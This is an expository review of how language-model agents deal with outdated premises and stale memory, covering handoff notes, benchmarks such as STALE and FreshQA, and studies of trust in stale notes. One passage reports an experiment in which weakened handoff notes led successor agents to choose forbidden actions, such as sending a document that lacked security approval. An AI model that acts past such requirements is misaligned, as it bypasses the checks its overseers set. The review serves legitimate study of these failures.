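A signpost can prompt a check months before the review date. The review date prompts one even when a change produces no signpost, such as when an update adds handwriting support without mentioning it. The evidence includes the test's settings because the assumption may have been false from the start. Someone who knows the tool might notice that the default settings are wrong for handwriting.

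The last column lets an agent respond differently to different failures. The agent could finish a small batch after a price rise, but it must not send another page after the agreement ends. A later session can also set alternative-based monitors on the rejected options.

### Checks that run automatically

A register works only if somebody reads it. In 1995 Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather proposed requirements monitoring, adding code to a running system to gather evidence of whether it still meets its requirements, and illustrated the idea with two commercial systems. One aim was to alert people when they were using a system in an environment it wasn't designed for.

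A monitor for the document service could record the cost of each batch and the share of pages that come back with readable text. It would then detect a price rise at A or a drop in quality, but it would also have to monitor the domain knowledge to detect the end of the agreement.

REAssuRE, a system that Kristopher Welsh, Pete Sawyer and Nelly Bencomo described in 2011, does something close to this. Designers record the assumptions behind a choice between options as "claims". If a claim proves false while the system is running, the system can switch to another option. The designers of the document service could attach the claim "the in-house tool cannot read handwriting" to the choice of A. A program could run each new version of the tool on 20 saved pages and reopen the choice if the tool read them correctly. This works for claims that a program can test, but a person usually has to judge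 whether a transfer is lawful.

Some assumptions are already in the code as comments, such as "Remove this workaround when issue 412 is fixed." Rungroj Maipradit and colleagues call this on-hold technical debt, because the developer knows the code is not ideal but is waiting for something to happen elsewhere. They identified the category by studying 333 comments in which developers admitted to such compromises, then trained a classifier to recognise on-hold comments and extract the condition the developer is waiting for.

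The classifier reached an AUC of 0.98, which means it scores a randomly chosen on-hold comment above a randomly chosen other comment about 98% of the time. The share of its warnings that are correct can be much lower. If 100 of 10,000 comments are on hold, and the classifier finds 90 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, developers would get 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones. A result from a few hundred comments is therefore weak evidence of how useful the warnings would be in a large project.

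A follow-up study focused on comments that mention an entry in an issue tracker, a project's list of bugs and planned work. The study's tool first decides whether the comment marks code that must wait for the issue to be resolved or only cites the issue as an explanation. It then checks whether the issue is closed. In several open-source projects, the tool found code still marked as waiting for issues that had already closed, and the original developers confirmed some of these cases. A closed issue is good evidence that the wait is over, but not proof, since developers may also close an issue they have decided not to fix.

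The same method could catch outdated prohibitions if they included the condition for lifting them. For example, if the rule is "Do not use the in-house tool for handwritten forms until issue 412 is fixed", a simple script can check every day whether the issue has been fixed. Without the "until" clause, a program would have nothing to look up.

### What trace links cost

Some evidence suggests that trace links help the people who use them. Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed gave 71 participants maintenance tasks on two software projects, half of them with trace links. With links, participants worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. But Mäder and Egyed supplied the links, so the experiment didn't measure the work of creating and updating them.

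The effort of tracing is the main obstacle in practice. According to Mucha and colleagues, people often think tracing requirements to their sources takes too much effort, and commonly do it only where regulations for safety-critical systems require it. In the articles they reviewed, 73 passages described problems involving people, such as conflicting interests or workload, and 34 described inadequate documentation of the links, the next most common topic. These counts reflect how often researchers wrote about each problem, not how often it occurs.

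Trace links go stale too. When people find they can't rely on a link to be current, they often lose trust in all the links and stop using them. Mucha and colleagues found no solution in the literature for this loss of trust. They described the ideal as links that arise as a by-product of normal work, but judged that nobody had achieved this yet.

Language model agents come closer to this ideal than human teams because a program can log every command an agent runs and every result it gets. But such a log is long and does not mark which observations mattered to the decision.

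### Evidence with an expiry date

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *AI-Assisted Engineering Should Track the Epistemic Status and Temporal Validity*, a position paper, argue that AI coding assistants produce decisions faster than teams can validate them. They propose adding an expiry date to the evidence behind each architectural decision. Each piece of evidence has a reliability score between 0 and 1, which drops to 0.1 when the date passes. A decision is only as reliable as its weakest evidence:

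reliability of the decision = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ).

In one example, a team chooses the database program Redis because of a speed test (0.95), a traffic forecast (0.70) and the supplier's documentation (0.90). The decision scores 0.70, the lowest of the three, so the forecast is the first thing to improve. If the speed test expires, the decision's score drops to 0.1. The team must then repeat the test, explain in writing why it will rely on the old result for longer, or retire the decision.

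The minimum is easy to compute and shows which evidence is weakest, but it can be too high or too low. For the three assumptions behind service A, the lowest of the illustrative six-month probabilities is 0.37, but the probability that all three hold is about 0.19. The minimum is too low when any one support would be enough. If the customers' consent expires, the minimum for choosing A falls to 0.1, even though the agreement still makes that choice lawful. Gilda and Gilda acknowledge that the rule is too conservative for independent evidence, but their current program applies it everywhere.

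Gilda and Gilda also audited 62 decision records from two of their own projects and report that 23% had stale evidence within two months. One project had a single developer and the other had two. They set the validity periods after the fact, at 60 days for evidence in the first project and 45 days in the second. They counted evidence as stale once this period had passed, even if the decision was still correct. Each project had seven decisions with stale evidence.

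The 23% is therefore a rate of overdue reviews, and shorter periods would have raised it even if nothing in the world had changed. Gilda and Gilda point this out and say that they don't know when any of the decisions became invalid. Of the 14 overdue decisions, 12 were noticed during incidents or while developers were reorganising code. This suggests that the old evidence sometimes caused extra work, but the sample is too small and too closely connected to Gilda and Gilda to support a general rate.

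One of their sample records addresses the problem Ariane 501 had. It stores the version of a payment company's documentation that supported a decision and triggers an alert when the project moves to a newer version. In the sample, somebody reads the new documentation, finds that the assumption still holds, and updates the record.

Treude and Baltes, and Ghimire and Damian, compared statements in instruction files with the code itself, so their measurements are stronger evidence about staleness. But checking instruction files would not have covered the internal wiki behind the advice in the Amazon outage, since an agent may draw on any document it can read.

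### What handoff notes keep

When an agent stops partway through a task, its successor may get the files, a log, a note or some combination of these. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much each of these helps. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Another agent then continued from the same files. It received only the files, the full log, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fields such as changed files, test results and uncertainties. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of events, which are model actions and tool results:

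| Successor model | Files only | Full log | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4%, 99 events | 52.5%, 41 events | 51.4%, 53 events | 50.8%, 55 events |
| Gemma | 42.5%, 49 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 39 events |
| Devstral | 34.3%, 175 events | 49.2%, 73 events | 43.6%, 123 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Every kind of handoff information saved work. The full log saved the most, but the median first prompt with it was 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for either kind of note. The notes significantly raised the share of solved tasks only for Devstral. All three models are fairly small, with 24 to 31 billion parameters. The repository didn't change between the two agents, so the experiment measures how much work a successor has to repeat, not whether it notices outdated information.

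A handoff note can also keep a fact while playing down its consequences. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,296 simulated office tasks. In one example, a reviewer finds that a document needs security approval before it goes to an outside company. The handoff note mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality that should not delay the work, and the next agent asks to send the document.

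The researchers compared notes that copied the requirement directly with notes written under conditions likely to weaken it:

| How the note was written | Requirement weakened or lost | Next agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied directly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarised in a way that kept the structure | 27.8% | 0.0% |
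| Fitted the requirement into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |

The rates of forbidden actions depend partly on the instructions. The researchers instructed the next agent to treat the note as authoritative and not to stop because of caveats, and the agent could not see the full policy. Outside the experiment, an agent might check further. The tasks were also synthetic, and the researchers chose the conditions to stress-test the requirements, so the figures are not estimates of how often ordinary notes fail.

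In a second test, Sun and colleagues took 64 of the notes and added four facts from the original record: that the agent must stop, what condition is unmet, who can resolve it, and what the agent may do meanwhile. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 0.0%. It was 7.0% when the researchers left out the instruction to stop, and stayed at 0.0% when they left out only the unmet condition.

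This last result could encourage the bad habit of leaving reasons out of notes, because an instruction to stop works without a reason if we judge it only by what the next agent does. But an agent that reads the note after someone has granted the approval needs the reason to know that it may continue. Without it, a temporary block becomes a prohibition that nobody can check. Sun and colleagues kept all permissions fixed, and they suggest that future tests include cases where a change of judgment is justified.

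Errors can also build up when each note is based on the one before it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the player had to discover. In one setup, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters, which was enough for a designer to state all the rules of a game. For four of the six models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had after four rounds. For the other two, it did about as well as the single agent had after 2.5 or 3 rounds.

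Liu then let the writer of each note read the full record of all earlier rounds, while the next player still received only 300 characters. In the ten games where each model had lost the most, this recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. For the two stronger models, most of the loss therefore came from basing each note on an earlier note, not from the length limit.

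The ordinary chains were better at keeping correct statements than at fixing wrong ones. When a note by GPT-6.1 Sol stated a rule correctly, the next note did too in 89% of cases. When a note stated a rule wrongly, the next note corrected it in only 16% of cases and repeated the error in 60%. Only about 6% of the facts in later notes were wrong. The games' rules never changed, so these errors were false assumptions, not stale ones. A stale statement might persist in the same way, since the next writer sees only the previous note and one new round.

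Asking GPT-6.1 Sol to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open did not improve its 300-character notes. Adding four facts did help in Sun and colleagues' test, but there the researchers supplied correct facts from the original record. A form with good headings can preserve only what its writer has already worked out.

Liu recommends keeping the full record outside the agent's working text and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. The games are small and artificial, and Liu doesn't claim the effect would be the same size in real work, but storage costs little. If the record for service A linked to the log of the June session, an agent in a later session could look up the exact settings of the handwriting test, even if the note recorded only that the tool failed.

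## Do language models notice outdated premises?

Linking the choice of service A to the log of the June session helps only if the model that reads the log notices what has changed since then. Researchers test this by giving a language model a text with a false or outdated premise (an assumption the text states or takes for granted) and checking whether the model objects.

### Questions that take something false for granted

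The question "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" presupposes that power plants store current. They don't, so the best reply corrects the premise. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and found false presuppositions in about 25% of them. A similar dataset, (QA)², uses search-engine queries. Half of the 570 questions in its evaluation set contain a false presupposition, according to *PreWoMe* (2023).

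*FreshLLMs* (Vu et al., 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions about a changing world. A quarter of them have a false premise. For example, one question is about the round in which Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, but his vaccination status kept him from playing. GPT-4 corrected 66.9% of the false premises when graders judged only the main answer. Models from two older families, T5 and PaLM, corrected at most 1.6%. Several models could correct a false premise when prompted to check for one first.

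A premise can also become true or false after someone writes the question. In 2023, a question about how long Elon Musk had been married to his current spouse had a false premise, but it would become valid if he remarried. Vu and colleagues therefore gave each question a date for its next review.

Recent models can do very well at catching false premises, but often by rejecting true ones too. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared several ways of making models check presuppositions, using CREPE, (QA)² and two other datasets. In almost all settings, the methods that caught more false presuppositions also rejected more true ones. On cancer questions, Gemini 3 Flash with web search correctly judged 96 of 100 false presuppositions but only 36 of 116 true ones. On simpler questions built from a fact database, it correctly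 judged about 93.7% of the false ones and 76.3% of the true ones.

They also read 100 real questions to chatbots and found that about 13 had a false presupposition. If 13 of every 100 presuppositions about cancer were false, Gemini, at its rates, would object correctly to about 12 and mistakenly to about 60. With that share, answering without any special check gave the best overall results.

How often a model objects to a premise also depends on the task. When Wang, Shwartz and Gonen had Qwen2.5-7B fact-check single presuppositions about cancer without outside evidence, it rejected 96% of the false ones and 84% of the true ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) instead asked models whether whole questions from CREPE were sound. Qwen2.5-7B approved nearly all of them, with an average score of 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for questions with a false presupposition. A high score on false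 premises alone may therefore reflect a tendency to reject true premises too.

Arena, a platform that compares AI models, describes a related test called BullshitBench. Its second version has 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. The 88 model configurations tested clearly objected to between 2% and 91% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, while GPT-5.4 reached 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, perhaps because training on reasoning rewards a model for solving whatever problem it gets.

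### How STALE builds its conflicts

An outdated premise makes sense and was once true, so a model can recognise that it is outdated only by connecting it with something that happened later. *STALE*, a benchmark from May 2026, tests this with 400 scenarios, each with three questions.

In its main example, a user tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day and asks for advice on gear. Months later, the user says they broke a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer suggest a bike ride to the office.

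The researchers call this an implicit conflict and define it by two conditions. Suppose an old message mₒ supports a belief v. A new message mₙ creates an implicit conflict if:

- Given general knowledge K, the new message implies that v no longer holds, written mₙ ⊨ₖ ¬v.
- No message after mₒ, including mₙ itself, says openly that v has ended. "I no longer cycle to work" would break this condition.

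Half of the scenarios are same-attribute conflicts (Type I), in which both messages concern the same fact about the user. For example, someone who lives in Seattle later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. The other half are propagated conflicts (Type II), in which a change in one fact undermines a belief about another. The broken leg is a propagated conflict because the change in the user's health affects how they can travel. In the document-service example, an invoice from A at $1.10 is a same-attribute conflict with the recorded price. A court ruling against the treaty behind the agreement is a propagated conflict because it undermines the belief that sending pages to A is lawful.

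Some propagated conflicts are less certain than the definition suggests. In one example, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot and blames the relentless dry heat. The researchers take this to mean that the user has moved away from Portland, but a long holiday in Arizona would also explain it. A model that treats the message as a reason to doubt, but not reject, the belief that the user lives in Portland has arguably reasoned better than one that treats the move as certain.

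Language models wrote most of the material, in these steps:

1. The researchers listed 104 attributes of a person's life in ten categories, such as health, routine and social network. Qwen3.5-Plus invented a person and wrote a statement about one attribute.
2. GPT-5.2 wrote a later statement that conflicts with the first without saying so.
3. GPT-5.2 also checked that both statements were plausible, that they really conflicted and that the conflict was implicit.
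4. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the three test questions.
5. At least one of the researchers reviewed each case. They rejected conflicts that relied on a loose association or stated the change too openly.
6. Models turned each statement into a short conversation, and the researchers placed the two conversations among unrelated ones.

Each finished history has 50 conversations and averages about 152,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The researchers removed unrelated conversations that might contradict or add to the two statements. They also dated the final question so that the new situation would still apply, for example before the leg had time to heal.

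### Three ways to ask about the cyclist

The three questions test whether a model recognises the change when asked, whether it resists a question that assumes the old situation, and whether it uses the new situation without a prompt. The wording here is shortened:

| Probe | Question | The model passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| State resolution | Does the user still cycle to the office? | recognises that this may no longer be true |
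| Premise resistance | Since the user enjoys cycling to work, what new scenic route could they take tomorrow? | objects to the premise or takes the injury into account |
| Implicit policy adaptation | I have to be at the office tomorrow morning. What is the best way to get there? | gives a specific plan that suits the injury |

The model answers each question in a separate session, so it can't use one question as a hint for another. The premise-resistance question also leaves out everything from the new message, as if the person asking had missed it.

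For service A, a state-resolution question would be "Is it still lawful to send pages to A?" People don't normally ask an agent this before it acts on the note. The agent is more likely to get a request like "Since we use A for scans, upload this batch", which takes the old decision for granted, or just "Turn this batch into text." Scores on the second and third probes are therefore a better guide to how an agent will treat an inherited decision.

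### Results by model and probe

The paper tested nine language models without an added memory system. icedreamc, in *STALE and CUP-Mem*, the project's code repository, adds a tenth, Claude Opus 4.6. In the table, "asked", "premise" and "request" stand for state resolution, premise resistance and implicit policy adaptation:

| Model | Overall | Asked: same attribute | Asked: propagated | Premise: same attribute | Premise: propagated | Request: same attribute | Request: propagated |
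|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2% | 92.0% | 69.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 71.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.3% | 76.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 39.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.3% | 50.5% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22.4% | 41.0% | 25.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 42.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7% | 35.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.6% | 36.0% | 21.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 7.5% |
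| GPT-5.4 nano | 9.8% | 20.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.7% | 30.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 5.5% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.5% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.6% | 6.5% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

Premise resistance was by far the hardest probe for the stronger models. When asked about same-attribute conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the changes, but it resisted the outdated premise in only 30% of the same cases. It could evidently find and understand the new message in the long history, but it usually didn't when the question treated the old situation as settled.

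Propagated conflicts were harder in nearly every comparison. This matters for inherited decisions because news that undermines a decision often doesn't mention the decision, as with the revoked signing key and the restaurant's power cut.

A model can answer a direct question correctly and still fail to apply the answer. Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76% of the same-attribute changes but acted on only 39%. In propagated cases, however, Claude Opus 4.6 did better on everyday requests (36.5%) than on direct questions (21.0%). Perhaps a direct question about cycling leads the model to the old message about cycling, while a question about getting to work leads it to the user's present situation.

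Models also rank differently on STALE than on BullshitBench, which tests them with nonsense questions. Claude models took the top 11 places on BullshitBench, well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6 on STALE. Being willing to challenge a question is probably not enough on STALE, because the model also has to connect the question with a message from another conversation.

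A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, graded the answers. It agreed with human graders on 95.8% of 240 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. It accepted only 1.5% of the answers that humans rejected, but on everyday requests it rejected 7 of the 42 answers that humans accepted, or about 17%. If it made this error at the same rate throughout, Gemini 3.1 Pro's true score on same-attribute requests would be about 85%, not 71%. The same correction would raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's premise resistance score only from 30% to about 32%, so harsh grading doesn't explain the low scores there.

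Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions. Chance matters less, since overall scores had standard deviations of 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points when the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.5-9B the same 20 cases of each type five times.

### Finding the new evidence and acting on the old

In these tests, the plain models had both messages in their input. When a history was too long for a model, the researchers cut only unrelated conversations. The scores therefore measure whether a model uses evidence it already has. An agent that must first fetch the evidence can also fail at that step.

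The researchers also tested five existing memory systems, which store extracts from past conversations and retrieve some of them for each question. All five used GPT-4o mini, which scored 8.7% on its own. LightMem reached 17.8%, and the other four scored between 5.1% and 8.3%. CUPMem, the researchers' prototype, reached 68.0% with the same model.

LightMem often retrieved the new evidence, and the answer was still wrong:

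| Probe | New evidence among the 20 retrieved entries | Old evidence ranked first | Wrong answer although the new evidence was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| State resolution | 77.5% | 88.2% | 56.1% |
| Premise resistance | 77.5% | 84.5% | 99.0% |
| Implicit policy adaptation | 67.8% | 25.5% | 78.6% |

In one case, a user who had lived in Seattle for years later talked about settling into a new place in Austin. The model said the user had moved to Austin when asked whether they still lived in Seattle, but it still gave neighbourhood resources in Seattle when asked for them. For the second question, the old Seattle entry ranked first among the retrieved memories, and the highest-ranked entry about Austin was tenth.

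The old entry's position can't fully explain the wrong answers, because on everyday requests it ranked first only about a quarter of the time and most answers were still wrong. LightMem could also have resolved the conflict earlier, when it stored the new message and looked up similar old entries. The outdated entry was among the top three in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries for an update, so both versions usually stayed in memory with nothing to show which was current. GPT-4o mini is a weak model by the standards of late 2026, so a stronger one might use the same retrieved entries better.

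*Fortunate Recall* (2026) measures how much an outdated entry can matter. In its tests, the pass rate was 75.8% when the retrieved text contained no harmful outdated material and 6.0% when it did. If a system retrieves such material for a share π of questions, its expected pass rate is

(1 − π) × 75.8% + π × 6.0%.

The formula gives 61.8% when systems retrieve outdated material for one question in five. It assumes that systems differ only in how often they retrieve such material, but they also differ in how well they answer without it. The questions for which systems retrieve outdated entries may also be harder even without them, so the gap between the two rates may overstate the harm the entries cause.

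STALE also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, in the two Qwen models. When processing the new conversation, the models gave the old one little more attention than they gave its unrelated neighbours. STALE therefore found little sign that the models reconcile the two conversations before the question arrives. When the models answered everyday requests correctly, they had given relatively more attention to the new conversation while processing the question. These measurements come from at most 20 cases per group and don't establish a cause. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) found that other features of a text, including dates and labels, also affect which version a model follows.

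### Scores since May 2026

Developers have released newer models since these tests. *Evaluating memory in production agents*, a blog post by the memory software company Letta, reports that strong models such as Claude Opus 5 remove stale entries from their own memory, while weaker models make minimal edits. The evidence comes from a task in which the parts of one rule were scattered over three places, so the results aren't comparable with STALE scores.

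*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang et al., 2026) reused STALE's propagated conflicts in a different setting, where an agent leaves a team and returns after four other agents have changed the shared work. With the simplest method in the comparison, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 70.3% over the three probes, Qwen3.5-122B 28.3% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash 22.1%. The researchers' own memory layer raised these scores to 88.8%, 52.3% and 54.4%.

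In the original test, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged only 46.0% on propagated conflicts. Gemini 3 Flash comes from an earlier series, so the new setting probably explains more of the difference than model progress does. Gemini 3 Flash also passed both state resolution and premise resistance in 63.8% of cases, so it scored at least that high on premise resistance, compared with 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the original test. Whether a model fails on outdated premises therefore depends on more than the model itself, and the way it receives the history may make a large difference.

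In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran STALE with DeepSeek-v4-Flash and scored correct answers differently. Their memory system reached 52.0%, and their own version of CUPMem reached 51.7%. These later figures cannot be compared directly with the 55.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because each comes from a different procedure.

Newer models also show a gap between noticing a conflict and acting on it. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models on memories that conflict in ways the available evidence can't settle. The models were better at recognising and diagnosing the conflict than at lowering their confidence or asking the user to clarify.

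### Law, prices and software

STALE's scenarios are about people's lives. Of its 104 attributes, citizenship, insurance and software subscriptions are the closest to the assumptions behind service A. A model could be good at noticing that a user has moved house and still miss that a rule has been repealed, because noticing the repeal takes different background knowledge.

Legal status can change on a fixed date without notice to the people it affects. One FreshQA question asks whether Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* is in the public domain in the United States. The novel entered the public domain there in 2023, so an agent with an older note not to reproduce it would be following an outdated prohibition. FreshQA classes the answer as never changing, which is reasonable for the future but leaves out the change in 2023. Court decisions are harder because a ruling may overturn only part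 of a precedent, so a test would have to check whether the model can tell which part its decision relied on.

Prices change more often, so neither a model's training nor an old note is a reliable source for them. On FreshQA's questions about facts that typically change within a year, GPT-4 without web access scored no higher than 15%. Adding search results to its prompt raised its accuracy on the whole test by 32.6 percentage points, or by 49.0 points when graders also required every detail to be correct. An agent would still have to compare A's current price with B's to reassess the choice of A.

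*MEME* (2026) comes closer to software, with 100 invented histories from personal life and software projects. Each history states rules about how some facts depend on others, and then one of the facts changes. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) describes the two tasks that test the consequences:

- In Cascade, the model must apply a stated rule to work out the new value of a dependent fact.
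- In Absence, the history gives no new value, and the model must recognise that the old one is no longer trustworthy.

Absence resembles the email that announced A's new price list without figures.

*MEME* reports that six memory systems averaged 2.9% on Cascade and 1.4% on Absence, though they did adequately on facts that hadn't changed. They failed even when the dependent fact was only one step from the changed one. Most stronger language models didn't close the gap, except in an agent that kept its memory in files and used Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-4.1 mini with the whole history in its prompt scored 41% across all the tasks, more than five of the six memory systems, so some of the failure probably comes from what the memory systems store and retrieve.

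In both STALE and MEME, some message reports a change. A tool can also change without any message, as when an update adds handwriting support that the release notes omit. *TEPA* (2026) includes a controlled test of a hidden reversal that makes a previously correct solution wrong. A fixed program carries out the tasks, so the result shows whether the memory system drops the old solution, not whether a language model would notice the problem.

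A hidden reversal makes the old solution fail, which gives the memory system some evidence. Extending an in-house tool causes no such failure, so a test of this case would have to give the agent a chance to try the tool again and record whether it does.

### False alarms

Every scenario in STALE contains a conflict, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model doubts a belief that is still true. A model that answered every direct question with "that may no longer be true" would pass state resolution in all 400 scenarios. The everyday requests are harder to pass this way because the grader rejects vague answers, but none of them involves a user whose situation has stayed the same.

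An agent that raises false alarms wastes effort on unnecessary checks and may abandon sound decisions. The cancer questions show how large this problem can be, and Park and colleagues also found false alarms when they withdrew evidence that an answer didn't need.

*PACMI* (2026) tested a premise checker on 100 questions with an outdated premise, 100 about the current situation and 100 about the past. The checker made no errors. But another part of the system had already sorted the facts into current and outdated, and the questions about the past referred to it explicitly. The checker only had to compare each premise with two labelled lists, which is much easier than finding a conflict in a long history.

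Wang, Zhao and colleagues wrote 50 cases that test for both kinds of error. In 17 of them, a related belief should at least partly survive the change, for example because it has another source of support. With the full history in its prompt, DeepSeek-v4-Flash had an over-invalidation rate of 12.1% and an under-invalidation rate of 33.8%, so it more often kept conclusions it should have withdrawn. When the model itself revised the stored beliefs, without a record of what depended on what, over-invalidation rose to 29.0%. The exact rates are uncertain because the sample is small and the researchers no longer have a record of how many runs they combined.

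For inherited decisions, a balanced test could pair each change that should overturn the decision with a similar one that shouldn't:

| Assumption behind choosing A | The choice should stand | The choice should be reopened |
|---|---|---|
| A costs less than B | A raises its price from $0.40 to $0.60 | A raises its price to $1.10 |
| Sending pages to A is lawful | The agreement ends, but all the customers have given valid consent | The agreement ends and there is no other legal basis |
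| The in-house tool can't read handwriting | A new version reads printed text faster | A new version reads handwriting |

An agent that ignored all news would get only the first column right, and an agent that reopened the decision after any news would get only the second right. To get both right, an agent would have to work out how each change affects the reasons for choosing A.

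## What makes a model trust an outdated note over current evidence

An agent can have the current facts in its prompt and still act on an old note. STALE measured how often this happens, but didn't isolate the features of the text that cause it. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran tested four such features on Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

### Reliance and net harm

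In each of the test's 300 scenarios, the model picks one of three actions. In half of them, the Benefit suite, the model needs a stored fact. For example, if a user says to book "my usual airline", the model can only guess unless a memory names the airline. In the other half, the Safety suite, the prompt contains the current facts. In one item, a calendar entry puts a meeting in Room B. The stored memory may be missing, agree with the calendar, name Room A, or name both rooms, but the correct action is always to book Room B.

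Hu and Ramachandran report two measures:

- Reliance is the share of cases in which the model acts on the stale value.
- The memory's net effect is Δ = accuracy with the memory − accuracy without any memory. If Δ is negative, the model would have done better without the memory.

Equal reliance on stale memories can do very different amounts of harm, depending on how accurate the model is without them. The 8B model followed the stale memory every time in both the Benefit suite and the hardest version of the Safety suite. Its accuracy fell by 37 percentage points in the Benefit suite, because without a memory it guessed right only 37% of the time. In that version of the Safety suite, its accuracy fell by 100 points, because without the memory it always read the answer from the current record.

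Reliance in the Benefit suite was between 92% and 100% at every size. Hu and Ramachandran call this over-trust, but nothing in those prompts contradicts the note, so the models had little reason to do anything else. The Safety suite is the better test of judgment. In it, the researchers made the stale note look more credible over four levels, for example by giving it a later date than the current record. The table shows reliance on the stale note:

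| Model | Plain note | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 19% | 48% | 43% | 63% |
| 1.7B | 0% | 43% | 45% | 72% |
| 4B | 0% | 9% | 83% | 93% |
| 8B | 0% | 2% | 94% | 100% |

Only the smallest model followed a plain stale note. At the two highest levels, the larger models did worse than the smaller ones.

### Date, label, source and position

To separate the causes, Hu and Ramachandran gave each of four features a misleading and a harmless setting, and ran the Safety scenarios in all 16 combinations. A feature's main effect is the average reliance in the eight combinations with its misleading setting, minus the average in the other eight. In percentage points, the effects were:

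| Misleading setting | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stale note has no label marking it as a note | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| The stale note has a later date than the current record | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| The stale note names an official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| The stale note comes first | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

The date mattered most for the two larger models. Reliance on the note jumped when it was just one day newer than the record, and larger gaps added little. In a separate check, the larger models read the dates correctly, so they weren't overlooking them. Outside the test, a later date is usually a good reason to prefer one record to another, but these models apparently gave it too much weight against a source that the scenario treats as authoritative.

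A note's date can mislead an agent because it may show when someone last wrote the note rather than when anyone last checked the fact. Suppose an agent tidies the notes on document services today and copies "A costs $0.40" into a new file. That file has a later date than last week's price list, which gives A's price as $1.10. An agent that goes by the date would use the old price.

Restoring the label removed the jump caused by the date. The main effects don't show combinations like this one because they average over all the other settings. Keeping notes visibly separate from current records is therefore an easy precaution, and it helped at every size.

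Hu and Ramachandran repeated the test with three Llama models. A later date again raised reliance, by 53 points in the 3B model and 41 in the 8B model, but by only 6 in the 1B model. Placing the stale note first never raised reliance in any of them, so the reversal between small and large models may be specific to Qwen3.

Other studies also find that the order of the text matters, though not for every model. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open-weight models a written summary and a series of measurements that pointed to opposite predictions. Accuracy was generally higher when the correct source came last. But *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) compared 13 models and found that order had almost no effect on some stronger ones, including GPT-6 Sol.

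### Metadata and resolving the conflict in advance

Hu and Ramachandran compared three ways of presenting a conflict. The raw version contains both items without marking either. The metadata version gives each item's source and date. In the third version, the researchers resolved the conflict in advance by removing the stale item. Accuracy was:

| Model | Raw | With metadata | Stale item removed |
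|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| 1.7B | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| 4B | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 8B | 41% | 95% | 100% |

Metadata alone brought the two larger models to at least 90%, but the smaller ones needed the conflict resolved for them. Metadata presumably helps only if it is right, since a false date misled the larger models more than anything else did. Removing the stale item works at every model size, but something must first identify it, which was the agent's original problem. The result suggests that memory systems should identify stale records when storing or retrieving them, instead of leaving this to the model.

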